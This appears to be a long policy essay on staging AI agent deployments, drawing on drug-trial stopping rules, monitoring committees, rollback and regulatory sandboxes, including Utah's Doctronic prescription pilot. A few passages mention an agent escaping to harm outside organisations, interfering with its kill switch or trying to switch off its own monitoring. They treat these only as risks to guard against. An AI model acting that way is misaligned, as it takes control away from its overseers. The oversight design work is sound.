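*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later treated the men, gives the timeline. Clinic staff started the first infusion at 8 a.m. and another every ten minutes, so they reached the eighth man after 70 minutes. The severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. By the time the first man could have shown a reaction, most of the others already had the drug in their blood.

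Within 16 hours, all six men were in intensive care with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. Monitoring was slow as well. Under the trial's plan, an outside laboratory analysed blood samples eight hours after infusion, so the clinic did not have the results while the men were getting worse.

An official inquiry led by Gordon Duff found that staff should have observed each volunteer before giving the drug to the next, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007). All six men reacted within 90 minutes, so a two-hour wait after the first dose would probably have spared the other five.

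European regulators issued a guideline on first trials of drugs in people in 2007. They revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016, as *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* recounts. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, one person in each group should normally receive the drug first, alone or alongside one person on placebo. Staff then wait and review the data before treating the rest of the group. How long they wait depends on how the drug works and how uncertain its effects are.

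Researchers must also review each group's results before starting the next. They may extend this review within preset limits if something unexpected appears, but must submit a formal change to the trial to shorten it. AI developers could usefully make their own reviews easier to extend than to shorten, since the pressure on a trial is nearly always to go faster.

### One team first

For the email agent, a single team can take the place of the first volunteer. Ten employees might use the agent for a week while the other 190 wait. If a review finds no reason to stop, 40 more join, and the last 150 follow after another wait. Starting with a team is better than starting with one person because some faults appear only when colleagues use the agent with each other, such as when two agents keep answering each other's messages. At each step, the company should add people or powers, but not both,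 or it will struggle to tell which caused a new problem.

How long to wait depends on how long mistakes take to surface. The company can estimate this beforehand by planting harmless errors in a rehearsal and recording when staff notice them. If staff take eight days to find nine-tenths of the errors, a two-day wait will reveal little. Some harms will appear only after any practical wait has ended, such as when a thief uses a leaked password months later. Under the European guideline, reviewers check for late reactions by looking again at all earlier groups each time, not only at the latest one.

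The comparison with medicine fails in one respect because volunteers' bodies differ, whereas copies of one model share the same faults. Suppose a certain invoice layout makes the agent pay the wrong account. The legal team goes first and finishes its week without an incident because it receives no invoices. When the accounts department joins, 30 copies of the agent can make the same mistake on the same morning. The company should therefore stagger the trial by type of work as well as by headcount, starting with one or two people in each new department.

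A drug's side effects also stay mostly within the person who takes it, while the agent's mistakes reach customers. A model that escapes can damage organisations outside the trial, as happened to Hugging Face. Starting with ten employees doesn't limit what each copy can reach, so the company has to restrict the agent's network access and permissions separately.

Doctors cannot take back an antibody after infusing it, but a company can cut off an AI agent in seconds, provided that somebody has noticed the problem and the agent cannot interfere with the switch.

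### A stopping rule in numbers

Suppose all 200 employees now have the agent and each uses it for five sessions a day, for a total of 20,000 sessions over 20 working days. The company calls an incident serious if somebody needs more than an hour to restore lost or damaged work, and decides it can tolerate one per 10,000 sessions. An agent at exactly that rate will cause two serious incidents on average, but chance will sometimes produce three or four, so the company chooses to stop at six.

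If incidents are rare and independent of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k of them when the average is m:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The chance that an acceptable agent reaches six is 1 minus the chance of five or fewer. With m = 2, that is

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33 + 0.67 + 0.27) ≈ 1 − 0.983 = 1.7%.

An agent with four times the tolerable rate causes eight incidents on average. The chance that the rule stops it is

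1 − e^(−8) × (1 + 8 + 32 + 85.3 + 170.7 + 273.1) ≈ 1 − 0.191 = 81%.

Other limits strike a different balance.

| Stop at | Chance of stopping an acceptable agent | Chance of stopping one four times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 incident | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 incidents | 14% | 96% |
| 5 incidents | 5% | 90% |
| 6 incidents | 1.7% | 81% |
| 7 incidents | 0.5% | 69% |

A limit of six incidents is reasonable if stopping means cancelling the project. If stopping means a two-day pause to investigate, five would be better, because a false alarm then delays the work by only two days and the rule misses half as many bad agents. Neither limit reliably catches an agent that is only somewhat too dangerous. At twice the tolerable rate, the average is four incidents, and the rule of six stops the agent 21% of the time.

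The company would do better to count incidents every day than once at the end of the month, because it could then stop on the day of the sixth incident. For an agent that causes incidents at four times the tolerable rate, that comes on about day 15 on average. Daily counting adds no false alarms as long as the limit stays at six for the whole month, because the total never falls.

If three incidents happen in the first few days, waiting for a sixth is still slow. The company might therefore set a limit that rises over the month, stopping at two incidents by day 2, three by day 5, four by day 10, five by day 15 or six by day 20. An acceptable agent has less than a 2% chance of reaching each of these limits by its date, but with five limits the total risk of a false alarm rises to about 5%. By day 10, the company has a 61% chance of having stopped an agent with four times the tolerable rate,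 compared with 21% under the fixed limit. That seems a good trade when a pause causes little disruption. A manager who checks the figures each day and stops whenever they seem bad is also using a rising limit, but doesn't know its false alarm rate.

These calculations assume that incidents are independent, which is doubtful because one fault can cause several. Suppose each fault strikes two employees at once, so that incidents always come in pairs. An acceptable agent still averages two incidents, but that is now one pair, and three pairs reach the limit. The chance of a false alarm rises from 1.7% to 8%, while the chance of catching the agent that is four times worse falls from 81% to 76%. The company should record the cause of each incident as well as the number, and if several incidents share a cause, it should fix that fault at once, whatever the total.

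Some harms need a stopping limit of one case. If a customer's medical letter reaches a stranger, the disclosure cannot be undone. Suppose the company would tolerate this once in 10 million sessions. It would then expect 0.002 cases in 20,000 sessions, so the chance of seeing even one would be about 0.2% if the agent were as safe as required. One case is therefore strong evidence that the agent is not safe enough, and waiting for a second to confirm this would mean letting another person come to harm. The same limit should apply to some failed attempts, such as the agent trying to switch off its own monitoring.

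Drug trials use a similar scale. In trials with healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency calls for stopping after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two reactions in the same group that are severe but not classed as serious. In its guideline, the agency also asks for "unambiguous stopping rules" that state whether each stop is temporary or final. If a dose triggers one of the rules on raising the dose, researchers may not repeat it, but they may try a lower one. For the email agent, that would mean restarting with fewer powers, for instance drafting messages but not sending them.

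### Who may stop the trial

Someone still has to apply a numerical rule. Large drug trials often use a data monitoring committee, a group of experts that reviews results while the trial is running. FDA's draft *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) sets out how these committees should work. The agency had not finalized the draft when Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* described it. The sponsor, the company or institution behind the trial, appoints the members. They should have no part in designing or running the trial and no important financial tie to the sponsor apart from their fee.

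The committee is often the only group that sees results for treated and untreated patients side by side. This matters for harms that also happen without the drug. If older patients in a trial have heart attacks, reviewers can't tell from a single case whether the drug was to blame, so they have to compare the rates in the two groups. The email agent raises the same problem, since people also lose files and write to the wrong address without it. If the 200 employees lost an hour's work twice a month before the agent arrived, the agent may not have caused two such incidents during the trial. To find out, the company has to count such losses before the trial or in a group without the agent.

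According to the FDA, independence keeps the sponsor's interests out of the committee's judgement and lets the sponsor change the trial for reasons unrelated to the results without anyone suspecting that it has seen them early. A sponsor that decides alone must also weigh a possible harm to other people against a certain loss to itself. Honest managers can get that wrong, particularly when the sixth incident is open to interpretation.

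But the people who know most about a product have often worked with its maker, and the FDA warns against defining independence so rigidly that it excludes them. It suggests letting the sponsor's staff join the committee for some discussions, but not for sessions on comparative results.

FDA rules require data monitoring committees only for certain emergency research conducted without consent, though the agency strongly recommends them where participants risk death or serious harm. A committee may be of little use in a short trial, which can end before the members meet. For short trials, the FDA suggests planned pauses before each increase in dose, or an independent monitor who can act quickly. A month-long AI trial likewise needs one outside person on call and a committee that meets before each new group joins.

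An independent committee can normally only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides. This is too weak for an AI trial that affects thousands of outsiders. The committee should be able to pause the trial on its own authority, and the company should need the committee's agreement to restart it. Any employee should also be able to pause their own agent, and the engineer on duty should be able to pause everyone's, both without asking a manager.

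When independent experts only advise, officials can reject their advice, as happened in Utah. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. They complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting them and had allowed "AI or other financial motivations" to override its duty to patients. The state refused the next day, replying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, a doctor was still checking every renewal, and the state had no financial interest in the outcome.

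The point about doctors was a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't hold in the second, when patients can receive the drug before a doctor has reviewed the prescription. News From The States reported that Utah had received no reports of serious incidents, and that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately try to trick the system. A clean record under full review is weak evidence of how the AI will perform without it. The Utah Department of Commerce offered to review the data with the board as it came in. Requiring the board's agreement before each new stage would have been a stronger safeguard.

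Under the EU AI Act's *Article 76*, a market surveillance authority that learns of a serious incident in a real-world test may suspend or end the test on its territory. This is a useful last resort, but it depends on someone telling the authority about the incident.

### Rolling back

During a staged release, a software company can compare the new version's errors with the old one's before it widens access. If the new version does worse, the company rolls back, returning everyone to the previous version.

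Suppose the company retrains the email agent and the new version mishandles 1 task in 50. The 200 employees give the agent a total of 2,000 tasks a day. If everyone gets the new version at once, it will mishandle about 40 tasks on the first day. If only ten employees get it, it will mishandle about two, and their colleagues can keep using the old version. However, the company will have to run two versions side by side and will learn about rare faults more slowly.

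Rolling back to an earlier version of the agent does not undo what the new version has already done. Messages it has sent remain in customers' inboxes, and money it has paid may be hard to recover. The old version may also be unable to read files that the new one has converted. The company therefore has to keep backups and a log of every action, and should rehearse the whole rollback before the trial, including who will write to customers.

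The office also needs a way to work with no agent at all, in case both versions share the fault. After three weeks, some staff may have stopped sorting their own mail or lost track of which customers are waiting. Working one day a week without the agent would keep staff in practice and show how long the office takes to return to its old routine. The EU law reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* requires a procedure for promptly recalling a system when a real-world test has to end, but that duty doesn't ensure that staff can work without the system.

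### Paying for harm

Some harm will remain after the rollback, and a right to sue may not be enough to repair it. The TGN1412 trial ruined TeGenero, the company that the injured men might have sued. TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006, four months after the trial, and said the disaster had made it impossible to attract more investment.

The Utah agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact and requires Doctronic to have enough money to use the technology responsibly. It does not require insurance or a compensation fund, but it does protect the state by making Doctronic cover claims against the two state offices involved. Utah could have asked for more. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the state's law allows such agreements to include restitution to users.

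A stopping rule makes the cost of ordinary incidents predictable. If the company will stop at six incidents and each costs at most $5,000 to put right, it should set aside $30,000, plus a margin for incidents that happen before everyone loses access. Insurance would have to cover the rare, grave harms for which a single incident is enough to stop the deployment. The company should also pay without requiring proof of negligence, because an outsider whose letter went astray may not know that an agent handled it and has no access to the logs that would show why.

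### How stopping rules fail

A rule can fail because nobody can tell when it applies. Doctronic must measure how often its AI approves renewals, how often doctors agree with it and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor, but the agreement sets no threshold for any of these. The state says it may cancel the trial "if safety benchmarks are not met", but it is unclear whether 96% agreement with doctors, for example, would pass. The state can end the trial at any time and for any reason. Without thresholds, though, nobody is obliged to do so, and those who want to continue can describe almost any result as acceptable.

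Missing reports are harder to notice. Suppose the email agent causes incidents at four times the tolerable rate but staff report only half of them. The company sees four on average instead of eight, and the chance that it reaches its limit of six and stops the trial drops from 81% to 21%. Staff may stay silent because they blame themselves, are fond of the agent or think a form takes too long. The company can learn of more incidents by detecting lost files automatically, letting people report with one click and promising not to punish them. It can then plant errors to see what share still goes unreported, and lower the limit to allow for it.

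Doctronic must report complaints and harmful outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who reacts badly to a renewed drug will probably go to a hospital, where staff may not know that an AI renewed it. The company could ask patients about side effects and hospital visits a few weeks after each renewal. The agreement requires monthly reports but sets no deadline for reporting serious harm, so the state could also add one.

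Commercial pressure can undermine a rule even when the rule is clear and all incidents are reported. If five serious incidents have been recorded and a launch date is approaching, managers may decide that the next one was only moderate. They may start counting each message as a session, which multiplies the number of incidents the rule appears to allow, or reset the count after a minor update. To prevent this, the company should define incidents and sessions before the trial and have each case classified by someone who does not know the running total. The European guideline requires a written conclusion from the reviewers before a drug trial moves to its next stage, which at least leaves a record of who agreed to continue.

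Pressure to continue a trial also grows as more people depend on it. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that, by October 2026, Utah's programme included pilots with three other companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI), and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Each new participant makes stopping more disruptive, so the state would find it easier to put figures on its benchmarks before the next one joins.

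## Testing under a regulator's supervision

Utah could set terms for Doctronic's trial because it runs a regulatory sandbox, in which state officials may waive laws for the companies they admit. The company may do something the law would otherwise forbid, and a regulator with legal powers sees the plan beforehand and the results as they come in. Whether this arrangement serves the public depends on which protections stay in force and what the regulator learns.

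### From application to exit report

Most sandboxes follow a British model. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, announced its programme in 2015 and opened it to applications in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) describes the basic idea as a limited launch by selected firms, with fewer rules and less risk of enforcement. More than 50 countries have since set up sandboxes, and regulators have extended the idea from finance to driverless cars and legal services.

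A company that wants to join the FCA's programme explains what is new about its product, how customers would benefit and why the product needs to be tested in a sandbox. If the FCA accepts the company, the two agree on a test plan that limits the number of customers and the length of the test. A company without a licence may receive one restricted to the test. If a rule doesn't suit the product, the FCA can explain how it will apply the rule or, within its legal powers, waive it. The company then serves real customers under supervision and reports the results at the end.

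Suppose a firm wants to test an AI system that moves savings between funds, with at most 300 customers and £5,000 from each. Since the customers cannot lose more than 300 × £5,000 = £1.5 million, the FCA could require the firm to hold that much in reserve to repay them. It could then relax a rule on adviser qualifications without leaving customers to bear the losses if the system fails. Such a cap is harder to design for a system that can damage someone's health or reputation.

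### What the EU AI Act keeps in force

Article 57 of the EU AI Act adapts this model to AI systems that are not yet on the market. A national authority and the company agree on a sandbox plan, which may include tests in real-world conditions. Joining is voluntary. Under Article 58, the authority must decide on an application within three months, using transparent and fair criteria. Small firms take part free, apart from exceptional costs.

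The European version relaxes less than the British one. Its main concession concerns fines, and most of the company's other duties and risks remain.

| Matter | Rule in the sandbox | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fines under the AI Act | None if the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith | A company that departs from the plan loses the protection |
| Fines under other laws | None if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the system and gave guidance | An authority that took no part can still impose fines |
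| Damage to other people | The company remains liable | Injured people may still have to go to court |
| Significant risks to health, safety or rights | The company must reduce them, and the authority can suspend or end the test if that is impossible | The authority first has to find out about them |
| Results | The authority writes an exit report | The public sees it only if both sides agree |

Suppose a small company wants to test the version of its email agent that sorts job applications. The authority advises it to hide applicants' names from the agent, and the company does so. The agent still turns down too many older people, because it has learned to count the years since graduation. The company would pay no fine under the AI Act, since it followed the guidance in good faith. But a rejected applicant could sue, and the national data protection authority could fine the company for misusing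 applicants' data if that authority had no part in the supervision.

It seems fair to protect companies from fines but not from lawsuits. Fear of a fine would discourage a company from showing a regulator its faults, and immunity from lawsuits would leave applicants to bear any losses the experiment caused them.

Article 59 also lets companies reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as health, transport safety or public services, so the ordinary email agent would not qualify. Anonymous or artificial data must also be inadequate for the task. The company must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them afterwards, and the processing may not lead to any decision that affects the people concerned. A hospital could therefore use old records to develop a sepsis warning, but it would need another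 legal basis to use a current patient's data to decide on treatment.

When testing ends, the company can ask for written proof of what it did, in addition to the exit report. Regulators and certifying bodies must take both documents "positively into account", which should speed up the product's approval. But the documents do not certify that the product is lawful. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* explains that, under the Commission's draft rules, they are evidence only of participation and learning. A customer who sees "tested in a regulatory sandbox" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a guarantee.

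### Few European sandboxes are open

Article 57 originally required every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other states. Almost none were on track to meet that date. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox running, five states were setting one up, and sixteen had not announced any plans. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) gives the most recent count available, from May 2026, when still only one of the 27 states had a sandbox running.

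The EU then moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. The change also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for certain systems, including ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The email agent might belong in that sandbox.

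The number of operational sandboxes depends on the definition. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) treats Denmark's programme as operational too. A country can run a sandbox that advises AI companies on data protection long before it has one that meets every condition in Article 57, so a count of one probably understates how many European regulators have some experience of this work.

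Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems. By December, the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines also help companies that never took part, and they came out before the Commission had issued detailed rules. They do not show whether the 12 systems became safer for the people they affect.

### Sandboxes that mainly give advice

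Several older AI sandboxes offer guidance without changing the law. Norway's data protection authority worked with the country's welfare agency, NAV, on a model to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, so that staff could call fewer of them to unnecessary meetings. The published report found a firmer legal basis for using such a model than for training it on past claimants' records. Other public bodies could learn from this legal finding without repeating the exercise, but it did not establish whether the predictions would help anyone.

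The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, runs a similar programme and also publishes exit reports. Participants must still obey data protection law. These two programmes therefore mostly establish whether a company is allowed to do what it plans, which it can often find out before it exposes anyone to the product.

In the AI Airlock, the UK medicines regulator works with makers of AI medical devices to find ways to test products that existing methods don't handle well, such as a language model that may invent a detail when it summarises a patient's scan. Much of this work can use simulated cases. Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, which needed no exemption from any rule, paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. One of its main lessons was that testing the underlying model is not enough, because failures also come from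 the documents, instructions and software around it.

These programmes have improved guidance and testing methods, but they provide much weaker evidence about live trials under relaxed rules. Utah is the more informative case for such trials.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic's trial began in January 2026. Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company if it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The contract covered 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic must tell patients they are dealing with an AI and may not use their data for other purposes (Stanford FSI, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*).

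Patients confirm that they are in Utah and send a selfie and photo ID. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and a chatbot asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history. If the system finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that patients whose prescription is ineligible can get a free video consultation. One of the company's founders told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than half an hour. The service would appeal to someone who lives far from a clinic and is about to run out of blood pressure tablets.

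At launch, Fortune and other outlets reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The trial's written terms required checks only on renewals for the first 250 patients, so the early coverage made the trial seem more cautious than its terms.

The evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review). The company's only published study, which no outside experts had reviewed, found that the AI's diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 remote consultations, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026, Associated Press). Matching a treatment plan is easier than matching a diagnosis, since several illnesses may call for the same treatment. Neither figure measures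 how well the AI does the trial's task, which is to notice when a drug no longer suits a patient.

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state's AI office has started an independent review.

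An agreement rate of 91% sounds reassuring, but at scale it leaves many disputed renewals. The company's founders said that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Suppose there are 20,000 requests and the rates stay the same. The AI would recommend 14,400 renewals, and doctors would disagree with

14,400 × 9% ≈ 1,300.

In the first stage, a doctor sees each of these before the patient gets the drug. If doctors check only 5% of renewals, as they may in the third stage, they would see about 65 of the 1,300.

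Some of those disagreements may be trivial, and sometimes the doctor may be wrong. To interpret the figure, Utah needs to know how often two doctors disagree about the same renewal. If they differ in 8% of cases, the AI is doing about as well as a colleague would, but if they differ in 1%, it is doing much worse. The state could find out cheaply by having a second doctor with no tie to the company judge a sample of renewals without seeing what the AI or the first doctor decided.

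Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told Perrone that the system had been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial cases to doctors. Doctronic has a commercial reason to reduce these referrals, because each one takes up a doctor's time. But an AI that refers fewer cases will have to decide harder ones itself, so the 91% from the cautious version would no longer apply. Any such change should send the system back to full review.

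Some complaints have been about who makes the decisions. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees it. Smith also objects on medical grounds, because he often finds that a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. A blood thinner that was safe before becomes dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer, and although a chatbot can ask about symptoms, it cannot examine a patient who hasn't noticed any.

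Utah refused the board's request to halt the trial, but it has since removed several drugs from the list in response to safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania who does not oppose AI prescribing, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic could have collected such data without any change in the law, by running the AI on past renewal requests or alongside doctors who made their own decisions first.

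Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' fears for their income. Some doctors may well have such fears, but that doesn't rebut the point about ulcers, and Doctronic has a financial interest too.

Responsibility may be less clear in practice than it is on paper. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will be listed as the prescriber even in the later stages, when the AI decides alone. The company has also taken out malpractice insurance for the AI system, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A patient would therefore have someone to claim against, but the named doctor may never have seen the prescription.

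Utah also cannot waive federal law. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts think Doctronic's system does. The company regards its system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot. It has shown little interest in intervening, so for now the state's contract is the main safeguard.

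### Allen's case against sandboxes

Allen, a law professor at American University, argues that ten years of financial sandboxes have produced little evidence that they are good policy. The available studies find gains for participating firms, mostly in raising money. The FCA's favourable 2017 assessment of its own programme listed four successes. Three mainly concerned getting products funded or to market, and the fourth was that FCA staff had helped firms build in consumer protections. None of this shows whether customers ended up better off or whether regulation improved.

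Allen's most basic objection is to relaxing the rules. A sandbox removes protections for the public on the assumption that innovation will make up for the loss, and Allen thinks that many financial products offered little beyond a pleasant app. She extends this doubt to generative AI, partly because chatbots made mistakes in 2024, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". That part of her argument has dated quickly, but the rest does not depend on it, because even a very capable system may benefit its maker at its users' expense.

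Allen also doubts that regulators learn what they need to know. Firms volunteer for sandboxes, so officials don't see companies that designed their products to comply with existing law or companies that insist the law doesn't apply to them. Officials who have chosen and nurtured a firm may also start to see its problems from the firm's side, which Allen calls cognitive capture. This requires no bribery or bad faith, because an official who has spent six months helping a company fix its product will find it hard to conclude that the product should not exist.

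Her most concrete example comes from Doug Sarro's research on Canadian regulators and crypto trading platforms. The regulators kept using their sandbox tools to supervise platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox, so the temporary exception became the normal regime. The exception was supposed to be justified by foresight about risks, but the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after customers had suffered harm serious enough to attract public attention.

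Live testing may also be unnecessary. Allen cites a 2019 report, prepared for a United Nations adviser on access to finance, which found that regulators could settle most questions raised by sandbox tests without testing live. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would take. An office that answers companies' questions might deliver much of the benefit with fewer staff and less money.

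### The defenders' replies

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes at length, makes the main case for AI sandboxes. Legislation takes years and is hard to revise, whereas a regulator can change the terms of a test in weeks. Parliament's negotiators had to rework the EU's AI Act because the first draft was written before ChatGPT's release. Ringe adds that supervised tests can reveal risks to consumers before a product is widely used, and that regulators and companies write better rules when they work together.

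The removal of drugs from Utah's list supports his point about speed, and Spain's guidelines show that a regulator can learn something and share it. Allen had neither example when she wrote. But the drugs were removed after doctors raised concerns, and a regulator could have consulted doctors before the trial began.

Whether a sandbox adds protection also depends on what would happen without it. It adds protection if the company would otherwise launch the same product unsupervised, but removes some if the law would otherwise have kept the product off the market. Doctronic is an example of the second case, since Utah had to set aside its own rules before an AI could renew prescriptions. Many tests under the EU AI Act are closer to the first, because the company keeps its duties and liability and gains mainly a promise about fines. Allen's objection to relaxed rules therefore applies much more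 strongly to Utah than to the EU.

Her worry about closeness applies to both. Under Article 57, authorities must use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI", so the same officials have to support companies and supervise them. Ringe is right that officials need to work closely with a company to understand its product. One remedy is to have some staff advise the company and others decide whether its test may continue and write the final assessment.

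### Competition to be lenient

Companies can choose where to apply, and governments want to attract them. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have proposed licensing AI medical services, often using a template from the Cicero Institute. If Utah demanded a year of full review by doctors, Doctronic could focus on a state that asked for three months. Utah would lose jobs and publicity, while some of the harm from laxer supervision elsewhere would fall on other states' patients.

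Marcelin warns of the same danger in the EU, where well-funded authorities may run stricter sandboxes than poorly funded ones. Article 58 could make this worse by requiring states to recognise participation in one another's sandboxes and give it the same legal effect. A company that passes through a lenient sandbox therefore gets the full benefit everywhere. Recognition makes sense only if the standards are similar. The article also tells the Commission to set common principles for admission, monitoring and exit, and those principles will matter more than the number of sandboxes that open by 2027.

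On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The principles include procedures to suspend or end harmful experiments and guidance on analysing results. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) welcomed the Commission's proposal for this agreement as a quiet way to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. The agreement is only a recommendation, so a government that prefers to compete by being more lenient can ignore it.

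Co-operation between regulators is also difficult. An international network of financial regulators invited companies in 2020 to test products in several countries at once. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessments and two reached live testing. Allen found no later round. Regulators who want their country's firms to succeed may also be reluctant to tell colleagues abroad what went wrong.

### What a sandbox should record

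Much of what companies and regulators learn in sandboxes may never become public. Under Article 57, even the Commission needs the company's agreement to see an exit report. Suppose ten companies test similar recruitment tools, and four of the tools treat older applicants unfairly. If only the other six companies agree to publish, readers will see only favorable reports. National authorities must publish at least a summary of their annual reports, which cover incidents and lessons, but a summary can easily leave out how many tests failed.

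A better rule would make publication of the test record a condition of entry. The company could ask the regulator to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not the outcome.

| What to record | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| Every application, the decision and the reason | Whether officials favour certain firms or admit only easy cases |
| What refused applicants did next | Whether the sandbox was necessary |
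| Each rule relaxed, for how long, and what replaced it | How much protection people lost |
| The number of people exposed, all harms and near misses, and later checks on the same people | Whether the test was safe |
| Results for similar people who used the ordinary service | Whether customers gained anything |
| Tests that the company or regulator ended early | Whether the published successes are typical |
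| Staff time and cost | Whether simple guidance would have done as well |
| Rules or guidance that the regulator changed as a result | Whether the regulator learned anything |

Harms need the most careful measurement, because a company can truthfully report that it knows of none even when some have occurred. Utah could compare hospital admissions over the following year between patients who renewed prescriptions through Doctronic and similar patients who renewed through a clinic. The state should continue the follow-up even if the company leaves the sandbox during that year.

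A regulator can easily forget the applicants it refuses because it has no further dealings with them. A short survey a year later would show what became of them. Some may have launched the same product within the existing rules, which would suggest that admitted firms didn't need relief either. Others may have gone to a more lenient state, where any harm their products did would show what the refusal had prevented at home. If most gave up, the regulator should review its reasons for refusing them, because it may have kept out something useful.

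## Choosing participants and allowing for how they differ

A complete record of a trial can still mislead if the participants differ from the people who will use the system later. Suppose the company offers its email agent to all 2,000 office staff. About 400 volunteer, most of whom enjoy trying new software, and managers choose the 200 with the best work records. By the fourth week, 50 of the 200 have stopped using the agent because it handles their kind of work badly. The company surveys the other 150, and 90% say they would recommend it.

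A selection effect is a difference in results caused by who or what took part in a trial rather than by the thing being tested. Here it came from who applied, whom the managers admitted and who stayed. Nobody cheated, and the 90% figure is accurate for the 150 people who answered, but it is weak evidence about the other 1,850.

### Who gets into the British sandbox

The UK's financial regulator is unusually open about how it selects firms for its sandbox. According to FF News, participants told the consultancy Deloitte that they had applied to gain access to the regulator, test with real customers and look more credible. Some called admission a "badge of honour", so a firm about to seek investors has a particular reason to apply.

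The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require a product to be within the FCA's remit, meant for the UK market and ready to test, in addition to the novelty, consumer benefit and need for testing described earlier. An applicant must meet all the criteria. The readiness requirement favours well-run firms, because the FCA looks for a clear test plan, enough money and staff, and a way to compensate customers. The requirement to show a need for testing works against large firms, because having a dedicated FCA supervisor or a big compliance team counts against an applicant. The firms admitted therefore tend to be small but well organised, unlike the average applicant or the average financial company.

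The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) gives these figures. Two of the periods overlap.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, July 2016 to June 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
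| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The share in the seven cohorts ranged from 22% to 42%. Later figures are harder to interpret because the FCA now takes applications all year and had not decided some of them when it compiled the table. Across its innovation programmes in 2023/24, the FCA declined 71% of the applications it assessed, and more than two-thirds of those it declined failed at least two criteria. Most refused firms were not close to qualifying, so they are a poor comparison group for the firms that were accepted.

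### A sandbox that changes nothing

Suppose 40% of all applicants are strong firms, which succeed 60% of the time, and the other 60% are weak firms, which succeed 20% of the time. A sandbox admits all the strong firms and none of the weak ones, and has no effect on any of them. Anyone who compares the two groups will find a difference of

60% − 20% = 40 percentage points,

and may credit the sandbox with all of it. If officials had instead admitted firms by lottery, both groups would on average have succeeded at the same rate,

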